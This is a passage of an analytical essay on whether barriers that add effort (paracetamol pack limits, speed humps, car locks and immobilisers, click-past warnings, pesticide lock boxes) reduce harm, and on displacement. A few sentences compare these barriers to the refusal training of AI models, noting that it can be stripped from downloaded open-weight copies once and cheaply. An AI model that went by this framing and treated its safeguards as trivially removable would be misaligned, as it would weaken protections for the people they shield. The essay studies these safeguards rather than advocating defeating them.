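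Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, objected to the comparisons with aspirin and antidepressants. The 1998 law limited aspirin packs too, so a successful law would produce a matching fall in aspirin deaths. Doctors were also moving patients to newer antidepressants that are less dangerous in overdose, which would reduce antidepressant deaths whatever happened to painkillers. And failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove there was none. Gunnell had worked on the Hawton studies and so was not neutral, but the point about aspirin is hard to answer. Aspirin deaths were also rare, at fewer than 40 a year, and only about half were suicides.

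In their 2013 study, Hawton and colleagues responded to Morgan by adjusting their model for suicides by drugs other than paracetamol. Those suicides had fallen 25% below their own earlier trend, with no sudden change in 1998. The adjustment barely changed the estimate for paracetamol.

This adjustment is probably weaker than it sounds. The model already had terms for a change in level and a change in slope after the law, so the series for other drugs can only account for the quarterly fluctuations it shares with paracetamol. If both series had turned downwards for some common reason, the model's estimate of the law's effect could still have included the downturn in paracetamol deaths.

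A cruder check is to assume that, without the law, paracetamol deaths would have fallen 25% below trend, as deaths from other drugs did. Paracetamol deaths would then have been 75% of the number the trend predicted, but they were actually 57%. The estimated reduction due to the law is therefore 24% on this assumption, compared with 43% when measured against the trend alone.

| What would have happened without the law | Estimated fall in paracetamol deaths |
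|---|---|
| Deaths keep rising as they did before 1998 | 43% |
| Deaths stay at their 1998 level | 35% |
| Deaths fall below trend as much as those from other drugs | 24% |

*The first two estimates are from Hawton and colleagues (2013); the third follows from their figures.*

The figure in the last row may well be too low, because other changes would also have reduced deaths from other drugs, such as the change in antidepressants and the withdrawal of a dangerous prescription painkiller in 2007. The best estimate for England and Wales seems to be a real effect of between a quarter and two fifths.

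Scotland had the same law and the same packs, but Buckley and Gunnell cite two Scottish studies that found no change. Scotland has about a tenth of the population of England and Wales, so the same benefit per head would have prevented about seven deaths a year, a difference that ordinary variation could easily hide. The small number is a reason not to treat the Scottish result as a refutation, but nobody has shown that the law worked there. Scottish hospitals still admit about 5,800 people a year for paracetamol poisoning.

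None of these studies can show how many people died by another method instead. Total suicides in England and Wales fell over the period, with no abrupt change at the time of the law. A reduction of about 70 deaths a year is too small to detect in a national total, a problem the bridge studies also had.

### Who gets round the limit

Between 2008 and 2010, the Oxford team interviewed 60 hospital patients who had taken larger paracetamol overdoses. Gunnell and colleagues report that just over half had used tablets already in the home and 35 had bought tablets for the overdose; nine had done both.

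Ten patients tried to buy more than the recommended maximum in one transaction, and four succeeded. One of the four used an online pharmacy, which began to enforce the limit after the researchers told the regulator. Nine patients said they split their purchases because they knew about the limit. Some of these nine may also be among the four, so between nine and 13 of the 35 buyers knowingly got past the limit.

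Half of the patients had acted within an hour of first thinking about the overdose. For someone acting that quickly, a refusal at the till or the walk to another shop might make a difference. But seven patients had been considering it for more than a week, and having to visit another shop would not be an obstacle for them.

The law is meant to make overdoses smaller, not to prevent them. When the interviewers asked about smaller packs, 52 of the 58 patients who replied said they would still have taken an overdose, but the interviewers did not ask how much they would have taken. A better clue is that 35 of the 60 patients had taken every tablet they had, which suggests that for many people the supply determines the size of the overdose.

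The sample also leaves out the people the law worked for, because the researchers recruited only people who had taken a larger overdose. Someone who had found a small packet at home and taken only that would not have qualified for an interview.

*Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* (Brand, Bale and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by including overdoses of every size. It covered 127 people who came to the same hospital over eight months in 2022. Of these, 77% had used only tablets from home, 17% had bought them for the overdose and 6% had done both.

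The buyers were in more danger than those who used what was at home. They averaged 11 on a scale of suicidal intent, compared with 7, and took about twice as much paracetamol. Of the patients who had bought at least some of their tablets, 71% needed an antidote, compared with 43% of those who relied on the household supply.

In the terms used earlier, people who take what is in the cupboard are mostly casual actors. Those who go out and buy tablets are closer to skilled actors, although they only need to be able to find another shop. They are at the greatest individual risk, and the pack limit restricts them least. Yet about two thirds of the patients who needed the antidote had used tablets from home, because far more people did so than went out to buy them, so a measure that only reaches the casual group can still reach most of the serious cases.

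However, these were patients who needed an antidote, and nearly half were aged 12 to 16. People who die of paracetamol poisoning may include a larger share of determined buyers. The pandemic had also encouraged families to stock up on medicines, which may have raised the share of overdoses involving home supplies.

The limit's effect also depends on how strictly shops apply it. Buckley and Gunnell cite a London study, done three years after the law, in which 46% of overdose patients had bought potentially toxic amounts in a way that broke the spirit of the rules. They suspect that poor enforcement, rather than a bad idea, made the benefit smaller than hoped.

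### Smaller packs in Ireland

The typical non-fatal paracetamol overdose was about the same size in Ireland as in England, although Irish packs were smaller. If pack limits work by limiting supply, smaller packs should reduce harm further. Ireland brought in a law similar to Britain's in 2001, with packs a quarter smaller and a rule of one pack per transaction. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2011) compared 4,858 non-fatal overdoses at six English hospitals with 3,509 from hospitals across Ireland, all between 2002 and 2007.

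The paper explains this by Irish patients using more packs. This is a weak explanation because the researchers did not observe how many packs anyone used, but calculated the number from the size of the overdose and the local pack size. If overdoses are equally large and packs are smaller, the calculation will always give more packs.

Enforcement is a more useful explanation. After the Irish law came in, researchers in Dublin were able to buy more than the legal limit in a single transaction at half of the pharmacies they visited and at most of the other shops. Compliance had hardly improved when they went back a year later. English shops also broke the rules, but apparently much less often.

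Pack size did affect the amounts people took in both countries, with overdoses clustering at the local pack sizes and multiples of them. The comparison does not cover deaths or show whether Irish overdoses were larger before 2001. It may also miss some small overdoses in Ireland, where many patients have to pay to attend an emergency department and may have stayed at home instead. A lower pack limit probably achieves little if shops will sell a customer several packs at once.

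Australia introduced its own limits in February 2025. In May 2026, Chidiac, Buckley and colleagues, in *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, judged these too recent to evaluate fully. Their data, from 24,092 hospital admissions in New South Wales, predate the limits. About one in five people admitted after an intentional overdose were readmitted after another. The researchers expect pack limits to make overdoses less severe but not to stop people repeating them. Someone who survives because the packet was small still has whatever troubles led to the overdose, and may soon be in the same danger again.

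### Speed humps

Most of what people call speed bumps are actually speed humps, which are long, gentle rises across the whole road. A true bump is short and abrupt, and engineers advise against using it on public streets. *Vision zero*, a road-safety toolkit, explains that a hump pushes a vehicle upwards with more force the faster the vehicle is going. Drivers hardly notice the hump if they slow down, but otherwise they get a jolt.

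With speed bumps, people still drive and some collisions still happen, but at lower speeds. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 20 mph has 44% of the energy it has at 30 mph. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (2019), which pooled earlier studies, estimated that a pedestrian has a 5% risk of dying when hit at about 19 mph and a 50% risk at about 37 mph. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) analysed 202 recent American crashes. A summary from the researchers' institute, IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, reports that the risk of serious injury from a car of typical height rises from 9% at 15 mph to 52% at 35 mph, and that taller pickups do more damage.

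So there is a good physical reason to expect humps to save lives. The best-known test is from Oakland, California, which built about 1,600 humps between 1995 and 2000. Tester and colleagues (2004) compared each of 100 children hit by cars with two children who had come to the same emergency department for other reasons. Children who lived near a hump had 53% lower odds of being hit in their neighbourhood and 60% lower odds of being hit in front of their home.

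The Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *Bumps in Study on Speed Humps* criticizes the study's design. The foundation is an advocacy group, but some of its criticism is fair. The researchers could have compared accidents on the same streets before and after the humps were installed, but did not. Also, only six of the 49 children hit on their own block lived on a block with a hump, so a few more cases would have changed the result substantially.

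*Installation of speed humps and pedestrian-motor vehicle collisions in Toronto, Canada* (Rothman, Macpherson and colleagues, 2015) compared collisions before and after installation on about 400 roads that got humps at different times between 2000 and 2011. Collisions with pedestrians fell by 22% after installation, and those with children by 44%. The model did not account for the general trend, and collisions on Toronto's other roads fell by 9% over the same years. If the roads with humps would have seen the same 9% fall anyway, the humps reduced pedestrian collisions by about 14%, which is still worthwhile but much less striking than the Oakland figures. An earlier review, which Rothman and colleagues cite, pooled 14 studies of traffic calming in general and found no effect on pedestrian collisions.

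The strongest evidence is from London, where councils created 399 zones with a 20 mph limit between 1991 and 2007. Besides signs, these zones typically have a hump, a raised junction or an artificial bend about every 100 metres, and earlier research had found that they cut average speeds by 9 mph, to 17 mph. Grundy, Steinbach and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of 20 mph traffic speed zones on road injuries in London*, matched 20 years of police records to individual stretches of road. For each stretch inside a zone, they compared the change in casualties after the zone began with the trend on roads elsewhere in the city.

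Casualties in the zones fell by 41.9% (interval 36.0% to 47.8%) beyond the general decline. The number of people killed or seriously injured fell by 46.3%. Councils, like the authorities that put up bridge barriers, may have acted after an unusually bad period, so the researchers repeated the analysis leaving out the three to five years before each zone was introduced. The results hardly changed.

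The estimates are more sensitive to the period studied. In the data from 2000 to 2006 alone, the fall in casualties was 22.7%, and there was almost no effect for cyclists. Councils may have dealt with their worst roads first, leaving less to gain from later zones. Grundy and colleagues used this smaller figure to estimate that, by the end of the study, the zones were preventing 203 casualties a year, 27 of them deaths or serious injuries.

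Drivers who dislike humps can take another street, so the researchers also looked at roads within about 150 metres of each zone. Casualties there fell by 8.0%, so the benefit spread modestly beyond the zones. Deaths alone rose by an estimated 21%, but the interval runs from a 10% fall to a 52% rise, so the estimate is very uncertain. Nobody checked the neighbouring streets in Toronto. If drivers there switched to other streets, part of the 22% was displacement.

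The London figures can't reliably separate milder collisions from fewer collisions, because the police records include only collisions in which somebody was hurt. Recorded collisions fell by 37.5% and deaths and serious injuries fell by more, which suggests that collisions became both fewer and milder. But if a slower car knocks someone over without hurting them, the collision goes unrecorded and looks as if it had been prevented. The true reduction in *h* is therefore probably larger than the records suggest.

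### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

Any car can get over a speed hump, and a driver who doesn't mind the jolt can do it fast. Humps work because crossing one doesn't remove the next one, about 100 metres further on, or the same one the next morning. A driver could only get rid of them permanently by digging up a public road. Someone who drives a kilometre through a London zone 200 times a year crosses around 2,000 humps or similar obstacles and has to slow down for each of them.

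Many other barriers need defeating only once. A person who cuts a hole in a fence can walk through it every day afterwards.

In the earlier notation, a hump adds extra effort *d* to every trip. If a barrier instead takes effort *F* to defeat once and the person then acts *n* times, it adds only *F*/*n* per act. If the fence takes an hour to cut and the person uses the hole 200 times, for example, it adds an average of 18 seconds to each visit. A barrier that only has to be defeated once can therefore be nearly worthless against someone who plans to act often, even if it looks formidable at first.

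Speed humps also work without anyone monitoring drivers. *Vision zero* cites a study in which humps cut injury collisions by 44%, twice the reduction at sites with only speed cameras. A camera works through the risk of a fine, which a driver may underestimate or forget, whereas the jolt from a hump is immediate and certain.

These measures also burden law-abiding people. Speed humps slow ambulances as well as speeding drivers, so Toronto keeps them off its emergency and bus routes. Pack limits slightly inconvenience people in chronic pain who have to shop more often.

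The effort a pack limit adds is mostly repeated, since every extra packet means another purchase. A patient person can still spread those purchases over weeks of ordinary shopping and hardly notice the effort. The distinction between one-time and repeated effort matters less for a single overdose than for driving, because a one-time effort *F* spread over *n* acts is *F*/*n* per act, which equals *F* when *n* is 1.

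With AI models, *n* can be very large, because a user has to remove the refusal training from a downloaded copy only once. Someone who spends ten minutes removing it and then makes a thousand requests has spent about 0.6 seconds per request.

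## Effort and warnings: car security and online messages

Car thieves range from teenagers who want a fast drive to gangs that export cars or break them up for parts. Both casual and skilled thieves therefore try to get past car locks, and records of which cars are stolen and which are recovered give some idea of which thieves the locks stop.

A lock mostly stops casual thieves, so the remaining thieves are more committed and skilled on average, even if none of them has changed. Suppose joyriders commit 80 of every 100 thefts and professionals commit 20. A lock that prevents three quarters of the joyriding and none of the professional theft cuts the total by 60% but raises the professionals' share from 20% to 50%. Anyone who looked only at that share might think professional theft was growing.

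The obstacle can be tiny. Older Chevrolets had a setting that let drivers switch off the engine without locking the ignition. Chevrolet removed it from its 1965 cars, and thefts of those models in one American city halved within a year, according to a presidential commission quoted in *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025).

### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

A steering lock stops the wheel from turning when the key is out, but it is not a strong barrier. In 1971, London's Metropolitan Police reported that traffic officers could get past many of the new British locks to move illegally parked cars.

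Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* compares West Germany, Britain and the United States. West Germany required a lock on new cars and all but the slowest motorcycles from July 1961, and gave owners of existing vehicles until the end of June 1962 to fit one. Vehicle thefts in 1963 were 20% below their 1960 level.

*Crime as Opportunity* had reported a much larger fall in car theft, 63%. Webb explains that this was a mistake, because the German police statistics behind it included motorcycles before 1963 but not afterwards. Part of the apparent fall came from this change in what the police counted. The corrected figure of 20% covers cars and motorcycles together. The immediate effect on cars alone is unknown because separate figures begin in 1963.

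The later German figures are encouraging. Car thefts per registered car kept falling through the 1970s, while thefts from inside cars, which a steering lock doesn't prevent, rose sharply. If Germans had become more honest, both kinds of theft should have fallen.

British manufacturers agreed to fit locks to new models from 1970 and to every new car from 1971, but older cars stayed as they were. New cars made up 20.9% of a sample of cars stolen in London in 1969 and 5.1% of a sample from 1973. But over the same period, vehicle theft across the country rose 42%, and the risk to older cars nearly doubled.

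The London totals in *Situational measures and mechanisms*, 917 thefts in 1969 and 918 in 1973, probably match because the researchers drew two samples of about the same size. The paper instead takes them to mean that theft did not change overall. If thefts in London rose as fast as thefts nationally, thefts of new cars fell by about 65% and thefts of older cars rose by about 70%.

This also limits how much of the rise could have been displacement. Even if every thief deterred by a lock had stolen an older car instead, those thefts would account for only about two fifths of the increase in thefts of older cars, on the same assumption about London's total. The rest came from a general growth in car theft. So the British figures are compatible with anything from full displacement to a modest net benefit.

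*Steering column locks and car theft*, a British study, suggests in its official abstract that owners benefit only if a whole class of cars gets locks at the same time. In 1973, 37% of London's cars had one. The researchers expected 81% to have one by 1980, and casual theft to start falling then. In England and Wales, the rate of car theft roughly levelled off, rising by about a fifth between 1980 and 1990, while the rate of theft from inside cars doubled. Some of that doubling reflects better reporting and the spread of car stereos, so these figures exaggerate the contrast.

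A rule about new cars eventually covers nearly all cars, because old ones wear out. Downloaded AI models do not wear out, so an old one with weak refusals will work as well in ten years as it does today.

Researchers usually separate joyriding from professional theft by whether the owner got the car back. Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) report in *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a study for the Home Office, that the share of stolen cars recovered in Britain fell from around 80% to around 60%. Webb concludes that steering locks reduced casual theft but did less to stop determined thieves, whose thefts increased. Recovery is a rough measure, since some professionals strip a car and abandon the shell, and some owners fake a theft for the insurance money.

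Criminologists have suggested that Germany did better partly because it locked all its cars within a year, which destroyed a culture of car theft among teenagers. In Britain, a beginner could still practise on an older car. That explanation is plausible but hard to test. British thieves clearly learned to defeat the locks. Of the car thieves interviewed in Greater Manchester for a 1992 study, 38% said they could get into a car and drive it away within a minute.

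### Helmet laws

Theft of mopeds and motorcycles in West Germany grew rapidly, and by 1980 it made up 70% of all vehicle theft. Some of this theft was probably displaced from cars, because slow mopeds did not need a lock. But thieves also stole faster motorcycles, which did have locks, perhaps because handlebars give a thief more leverage than a steering wheel. A thief can also lift the front of a locked motorcycle and wheel it away.

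Motorcycle theft then fell as sharply as it had risen, after West Germany brought in helmet legislation. Total vehicle thefts in 1980 were twice the 1960 figure, but by the end of the decade they were back to about the 1960 level, mainly because moped and motorcycle theft had fallen. A 1989 paper by Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, which Webb cites, linked the fall to the helmet law.

The helmet law made unplanned theft harder, although nobody meant it to. Someone who notices an unattended motorcycle on the way home is unlikely to be carrying a helmet, and the police can now easily spot a rider without one. A thief who plans ahead can bring a helmet. If the law caused most of the fall in thefts, then most of the thieves had not been planning ahead.

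Webb's figures show no sign that these thieves went back to cars. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison in one country, so other changes in the 1980s, such as in the popularity of mopeds, may have contributed.

### Engine immobilisers

An electronic immobiliser prevents the engine from starting unless it detects the right key. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, and manufacturers began fitting them in anticipation. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

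In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) compared thefts of cars of the same model built before and after the immobiliser became standard. Comparing new cars with old ones would not have isolated the device's effect, because thieves prefer cars of certain ages and new cars have other security features. They used Dutch thefts of 24 popular models from 1995 to 2008 and adjusted for the car's age, the year it was built and the year of the theft. Because the device became standard on different models in different years, they could separate its effect from changes that affected all cars built in a given year.

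A 2013 working paper reports that immobilisers cut car theft by 72% but that theft of unprotected cars rose by 26%, leaving a net reduction of 46%. To check for displacement, the paper compares thefts of unprotected cars before and after protected versions of the same model were on the road.

The paper overstates the two falls and slightly understates the rise because it treats its coefficients as percentages, although the statistical model predicts the logarithm of the theft rate. A coefficient of −0.72 means a fall of 51%, −0.46 a fall of 37%, and 0.26 a rise of about 30%. *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), the final version of the study, reports a net reduction of 40%. Preventing one theft required fitting the device to 34 cars at €50 each, a total of €1,700.

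The working paper also breaks the effect down by type of car, which is the best evidence here on who gave up.

| Type of car | Estimated fall in theft |
|---|---|
| City car | 49% |
| Economy | 53% |
| Compact | 29% |
| Mid-size | 27% |
| Executive | 15% |

*Converted from the coefficients in van Ours and Vollaard's working paper. The estimate for executive cars is not statistically distinguishable from zero.*

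People who want a joyride or a lift home after a night out tend to take a cheap car parked on the street, while professional thieves prefer more valuable cars. Before immobilisers, executive cars were stolen about four times as often as city cars, so the device gave the least protection to the cars most at risk. British pack limits had a similar weakness, since they placed the least restriction on the people at greatest individual risk. The contrast between cheap and expensive cars may be somewhat exaggerated, because more of the expensive ones probably had immobilisers before these became standard.

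American data point to a larger effect. General Motors began fitting immobilisers to its most-stolen models in 1986. Farrell compared those models with similar ones that did not get the device. Thefts of new cars in the first group fell 78%, from 9.5 per 1,000 in 1983–88 to 2.1 per 1,000 in 1992–95. The comparison group's rate barely changed, from 4.5 to 4.3. Chance alone might bring a group chosen for its high theft rate back towards the average, but not down to half the comparison group's rate. The figures cover only thefts in the year a car was built, so they are weak evidence of how well the device held up as the cars aged. Chrysler's and Honda's theft rates also rose in the early 1990s, which Farrell thinks was partly displacement.

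Farrell credits immobilisers with the whole fall in American car theft since 1990, and argues that the Dutch estimate is too low. Morgan and colleagues at the Home Office tentatively attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall in vehicle theft in England and Wales to immobilisers. They calculate that fewer than 5% of vehicles had an electronic immobiliser when theft began to fall there in 1993. Theft of cars without security devices was also falling, as was burglary.

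Farrell replies that manufacturers protected the most-stolen models first, from the late 1980s, so a few devices could have had a large effect. This may explain why theft fell so early, but not why unprotected cars also became safer. For England and Wales, the Home Office estimate is easier to believe. The Home Office's international comparison still supports a substantial effect. In each of the seven places it covered, vehicle theft fell by 34% to 46% in the five years after half of all vehicles had an immobiliser.

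Farrell notes that in Britain immobilisers largely eliminated temporary theft, the kind joyriders commit, but not permanent theft, in which the car is never recovered. But Morgan and colleagues point out that van Ours and Vollaard also found fewer permanent thefts, so some professionals must have given up too.

In England and Wales, about one in nine attempts to steal a vehicle or something from it failed in 1981. By the early 1990s, around four in ten failed. Attempted car thefts began to fall later than completed ones. Farrell attributes this to some thieves who kept trying for a while before they quit.

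### The thieves who remain

For the first few years, an immobiliser that met the European standard was nearly impossible to defeat. Some thieves stole the key instead, from a changing room, a restaurant or the owner's home. Morgan and colleagues report that improved security deterred all but the most committed offenders, some of whom turned to burglary and robbery to get keys. These crimes do more harm than taking an empty car from the street. Van Ours and Vollaard cite anecdotal evidence suggesting that only a minority of thieves switched.

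About ten years after immobilisers arrived, thieves found an electronic way past them. The method required preparation and technical knowledge, and the Dutch data show no loss of protection up to 2008. By 2015 the necessary equipment was on sale, yet vehicle crime in England and Wales was still about a fifth of its mid-1990s level. Vehicle theft rose by 3% in the year to June 2015, its first rise in two decades, mainly because of more scooter and motorcycle thefts.

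Morgan and colleagues suggest four reasons why so few thieves used the new equipment:

1. There may have been fewer would-be thieves than in the 1990s.
2. The price, and the need to buy the equipment in advance, may have put off opportunists.
3. Cameras and number-plate recognition may have kept car theft unattractive.
4. Word may not have spread yet.

They call the fourth the most worrying. If it is right, a barrier is useful only until casual thieves learn what professionals already know. If the second is right, a barrier can stay useful long after someone has found a way past it, because getting the means to defeat it is also an obstacle. That obstacle is smaller for refusal training, since downloading a model with its refusals already removed is free and takes little planning.

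### Warnings that anyone can click past

An online warning adds hardly any effort, because the user can dismiss it with one click. If it works, it must work by changing what people expect or feel, or by interrupting them.

Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, studied how to deter people from seeking sexual material involving children. They tested warnings on people who did not know they were in an experiment. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used a fake advertisement for pornography whose performers were supposedly only just adults. They placed it on a men's fitness website they had set up, and it led to no actual pornography.

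A computer randomly assigned the 419 people who clicked on the advertisement to one of five groups. One group went straight to the fake site's entrance page. The others first saw a full-screen warning, with a different message for each group.

| Message | People | Tried to enter the site |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100 | 73% |
| Police may trace users | 81 | 51% |
| Viewing may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
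| Harm to viewers, or harm to performers (two groups) | 139 | 51–62% |

*Percentages from Prichard and colleagues, or calculated from their odds ratios. The last row gives the range for the two groups.*

The two messages about police and the law did best, which suggests that fear of detection matters. The message about performers comes closest to telling people that an act is wrong, since it mentions the distress performers may feel later. The other harm message appeals partly to self-interest, because it warns viewers that the material may change their sexual responses. The message about illegality mentions arrest, so its results can't separate respect for the law from fear of punishment.

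The differences between the warnings are also uncertain, because each warned group had fewer than 100 people. By a rough calculation, the gap between the most and least effective messages falls just short of statistical significance.

A later experiment with 474 people suggests that fear of detection matters less. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* compared a deterrent warning with messages that encouraged people to seek confidential help. Three quarters of the group that saw no message tried to enter the site, compared with between 35% and 47% of the groups that saw one. An offer of help does not threaten arrest, although it may remind people that what they are doing could get them into trouble.

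Neither experiment had a group that saw a blank screen or a neutral message, so they can't show how much of the effect came from the interruption alone. Fear of detection probably adds to the effect, but a warning can work without an explicit threat. People who run an open-weight model at home can learn from a refusal that a request is harmful, but they have little reason to fear that anyone is watching.

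The same group's second experiment, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), also shows that a warning stops only some people. The researchers advertised a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Some of the 528 people who clicked saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. Of those who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw the warning as text and 38% of those who also saw an animation of a man being arrested. The difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

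Warned users had two chances to turn back, first at the warning and then at the site's entrance page. Among users who reached the entrance page, 64% of the unwarned group tried to enter, compared with 78% of those who had clicked past the text warning. Those who got past the warning were more determined on average, as the simple model of effort and risk predicts.

The text warning turned away 45% of the people who saw it but reduced attempts to enter by only 17 percentage points, so most of the people who stopped at the warning would have turned back a page later anyway. Counting everyone who stops at a barrier, or every request an AI model refuses, can greatly overstate how much the safeguard prevents.

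Both experiments measured a single click. The researchers knew almost nothing about the participants and could not see whether those who turned back went to another site. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of crime-prevention programmes, gives the warnings its top rating, "Effective". Its review of the first experiment considered only the message about illegality and arrest, the most successful of the four.

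The results look worse among people who went on to offend. *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* reports interviews with people whose offences involved sexual images of children. Most said they had never seen an online warning. Those who had did not find it effective, and one remembered carrying on after reading that the images might be illegal. But these interviews leave out anyone a warning stopped, just as the interviews with paracetamol patients left out people who had taken only a small packet.

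Britain's age checks for online pornography add effort as well as a message. In *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults' Psychosexual Responses*, some participants said they watched less because the checks were too much trouble. Everyone the paper quotes on this point also described shame or discomfort, so effort may not have been the only reason. Others used a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and one called it "the easiest way around it". A VPN needs setting up only once, so the extra effort soon becomes negligible for a regular viewer.

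## Where people go when stopped: displacement, substitution and failed barriers

A barrier's value depends on how many of the people it stops switch to something else, and how much harm they do afterwards. Some of those who closed Prichard's warning page may have gone to another site. Similarly, some British thieves turned to older cars, and suicides by other methods rose after household gas became safe.

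Let *q* be the share of prevented acts that people replace with something else, and *r* the harm of the replacement divided by the harm of the original act. Preventing one act then removes, on average, a fraction 1 − *qr* of its harm. If half the people switch to something half as harmful, the barrier keeps three quarters of its benefit. If a fifth switch to something five times as harmful, the benefit is zero, even though the other four fifths give up. The *k* used earlier for suicide is *qr* with harm counted in deaths.

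### Why some people give up

*The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, says that whether thwarted offenders turn to alternatives depends on how motivated they are, how well they know the alternatives and how near those alternatives are.

Unfamiliar places and methods take effort to learn. A burglar who moves to a new district has to find out which houses are empty and how to get away. Displacement should therefore become less likely with distance, a pattern criminologists call familiarity decay. A casual shoplifter, for example, is unlikely to cross town to steal when the local supermarket improves its security.

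People who steal to pay for drugs, or who live by crime, are more likely to look for another source of money, but even they do not always find one worth the trouble. In interviews that the criminologists Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another target after having to abandon a break-in. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day. When police closed down a street prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade, which they had taken up because it was an easy way to make money. Sweden cut cheque fraud sharply with new identity checks, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had moved to other crimes.

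These explanations fit past cases well, but researchers have rarely used them to predict displacement in advance and then checked the prediction.

### How often crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention that allowed some check for displacement. An evaluation could make several checks, for example whether burglary had risen in the next district and whether it had shifted to weekends, so there were 574 checks in total. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

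They use "displacement" broadly, to include changes in the type of crime and in technique.

| What could change | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Technique | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

*Figures from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whose table adds up to 572 checks.*

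The even balance between displacement and diffusion comes entirely from the checks on place. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared 28% of the time and diffusion only 17%. The review is therefore more reassuring about crime moving nearby than about people switching to other crimes or methods.

Few studies have measured changes in technique well. One that did, by Kate Bowers and colleagues in 2004, tracked burglary after gates closed off the alleys behind houses. Over time, burglars used front doors more, but total burglary still fell substantially.

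The percentages also don't measure how large the displacement was. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" displacement. A small rise in the next street therefore counts as much as a large one, and some of the rises may be coincidence. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare sizes. Where crime moved to another place, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

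A more serious objection is that most researchers look for displaced crime only in the streets around the protected area, so they can miss crime that moves farther away. Suppose a scheme prevents 100 burglaries a year and the burglars commit 50 others elsewhere. If all 50 are in a neighbouring area that normally has 200, burglary there rises by 25% and researchers will probably notice. If the 50 are spread across a city that normally has 10,000, the rise is 0.5%, far too small to tell from ordinary variation. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing accepts that its figures may be too low for this reason, and because some offenders switch to crimes that police rarely hear about, such as shoplifting or internet fraud.

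A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, partly answers the objection. It covers 43 studies of measures in medium-sized and large areas, and displacement was uncommon there too. Offenders also tend to know places less well the farther away they are (familiarity decay), which gives some reason to expect few distant moves. But this applies more to burglars, who need to know the streets, than to people online, who can reach one website as easily as another.

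The extra benefit from diffusion may not last either. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd say it occurs because offenders are unsure how far the added risk extends and exaggerate how much less rewarding the crime has become. Offenders could correct both mistakes with experience.

### A lock with the key in the house

Crime researchers can rarely assign barriers at random, but a team in Sri Lanka ran a very large randomized trial of a barrier against suicide.

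Farming families in rural Asia often keep pesticides at home. In 2010, *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* put the worldwide toll from pesticide suicide at 250,000 or more deaths a year. The World Health Organization, the pesticide industry and the International Association for Suicide Prevention all promoted locked storage before anyone had tested whether it prevented poisonings. Small pilot studies had shown that farmers liked the locked boxes, but the researchers' repeated visits to check on them may have encouraged people to use the locks.

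Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*, recruited 180 villages with 223,861 people. A computer assigned half the villages to receive lockable containers. The team gave out 20,457 containers, enough for 95% of eligible households (those that farmed or had recently kept pesticides). Staff checked two weeks later that the containers were in place. For the next three years, nearly all the households got only posters and a reminder at farmers' meetings every six months, which is about as much follow-up as a public programme could have afforded.

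Other staff, who did not know which villages had containers, collected cases from hospitals, police and coroners.

| | Villages with containers | Other villages |
|---|---|---|
| Households storing pesticides at three years | 61% | 52% |
| Households locking them away sometimes or always | 53% | 5% |
| Pesticide self-poisonings per 100,000 people a year | 293 | 318 |
| Suicides by any method per 100,000 people a year | 39 | 33 |

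*From Pearson and colleagues. The last two rows cover people aged 14 and over.*

The rate ratio for pesticide self-poisoning was 0.93, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall to an 8% rise. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall of a third and recorded more cases than they expected, so they would very probably have noticed a large benefit but could have missed a small one. The higher suicide rate in the villages with containers could easily be chance, and there was no sign that people had switched to other forms of self-harm.

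Most of the 47% of households that were not locking pesticides away had none to lock. Among households that still stored pesticides, 87% locked them up at least sometimes. Only about 8% of all households in these villages had pesticides that they never locked away, compared with 47% in the other villages. Despite this large difference in the use of locks, there was little or no difference in poisonings.

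"Sometimes" may mean that the container stood open on many days. But if careless use were the main problem, the containers should have worked best when they were new. In the first year, the poisoning rate was 7% lower in the villages with containers, the same difference as over the whole trial.

A more likely explanation is that people at risk may have known where the key was, so the lock would have delayed them by only a minute or two. Earlier studies had found that families struggled to hide the key from the person at risk. A few patients told hospital staff that they had taken pesticide from one of the trial's containers. The researchers didn't ask the others because they wanted to avoid learning which villages the patients came from, so nobody knows how many people unlocked a container, found one open or got pesticide somewhere else.

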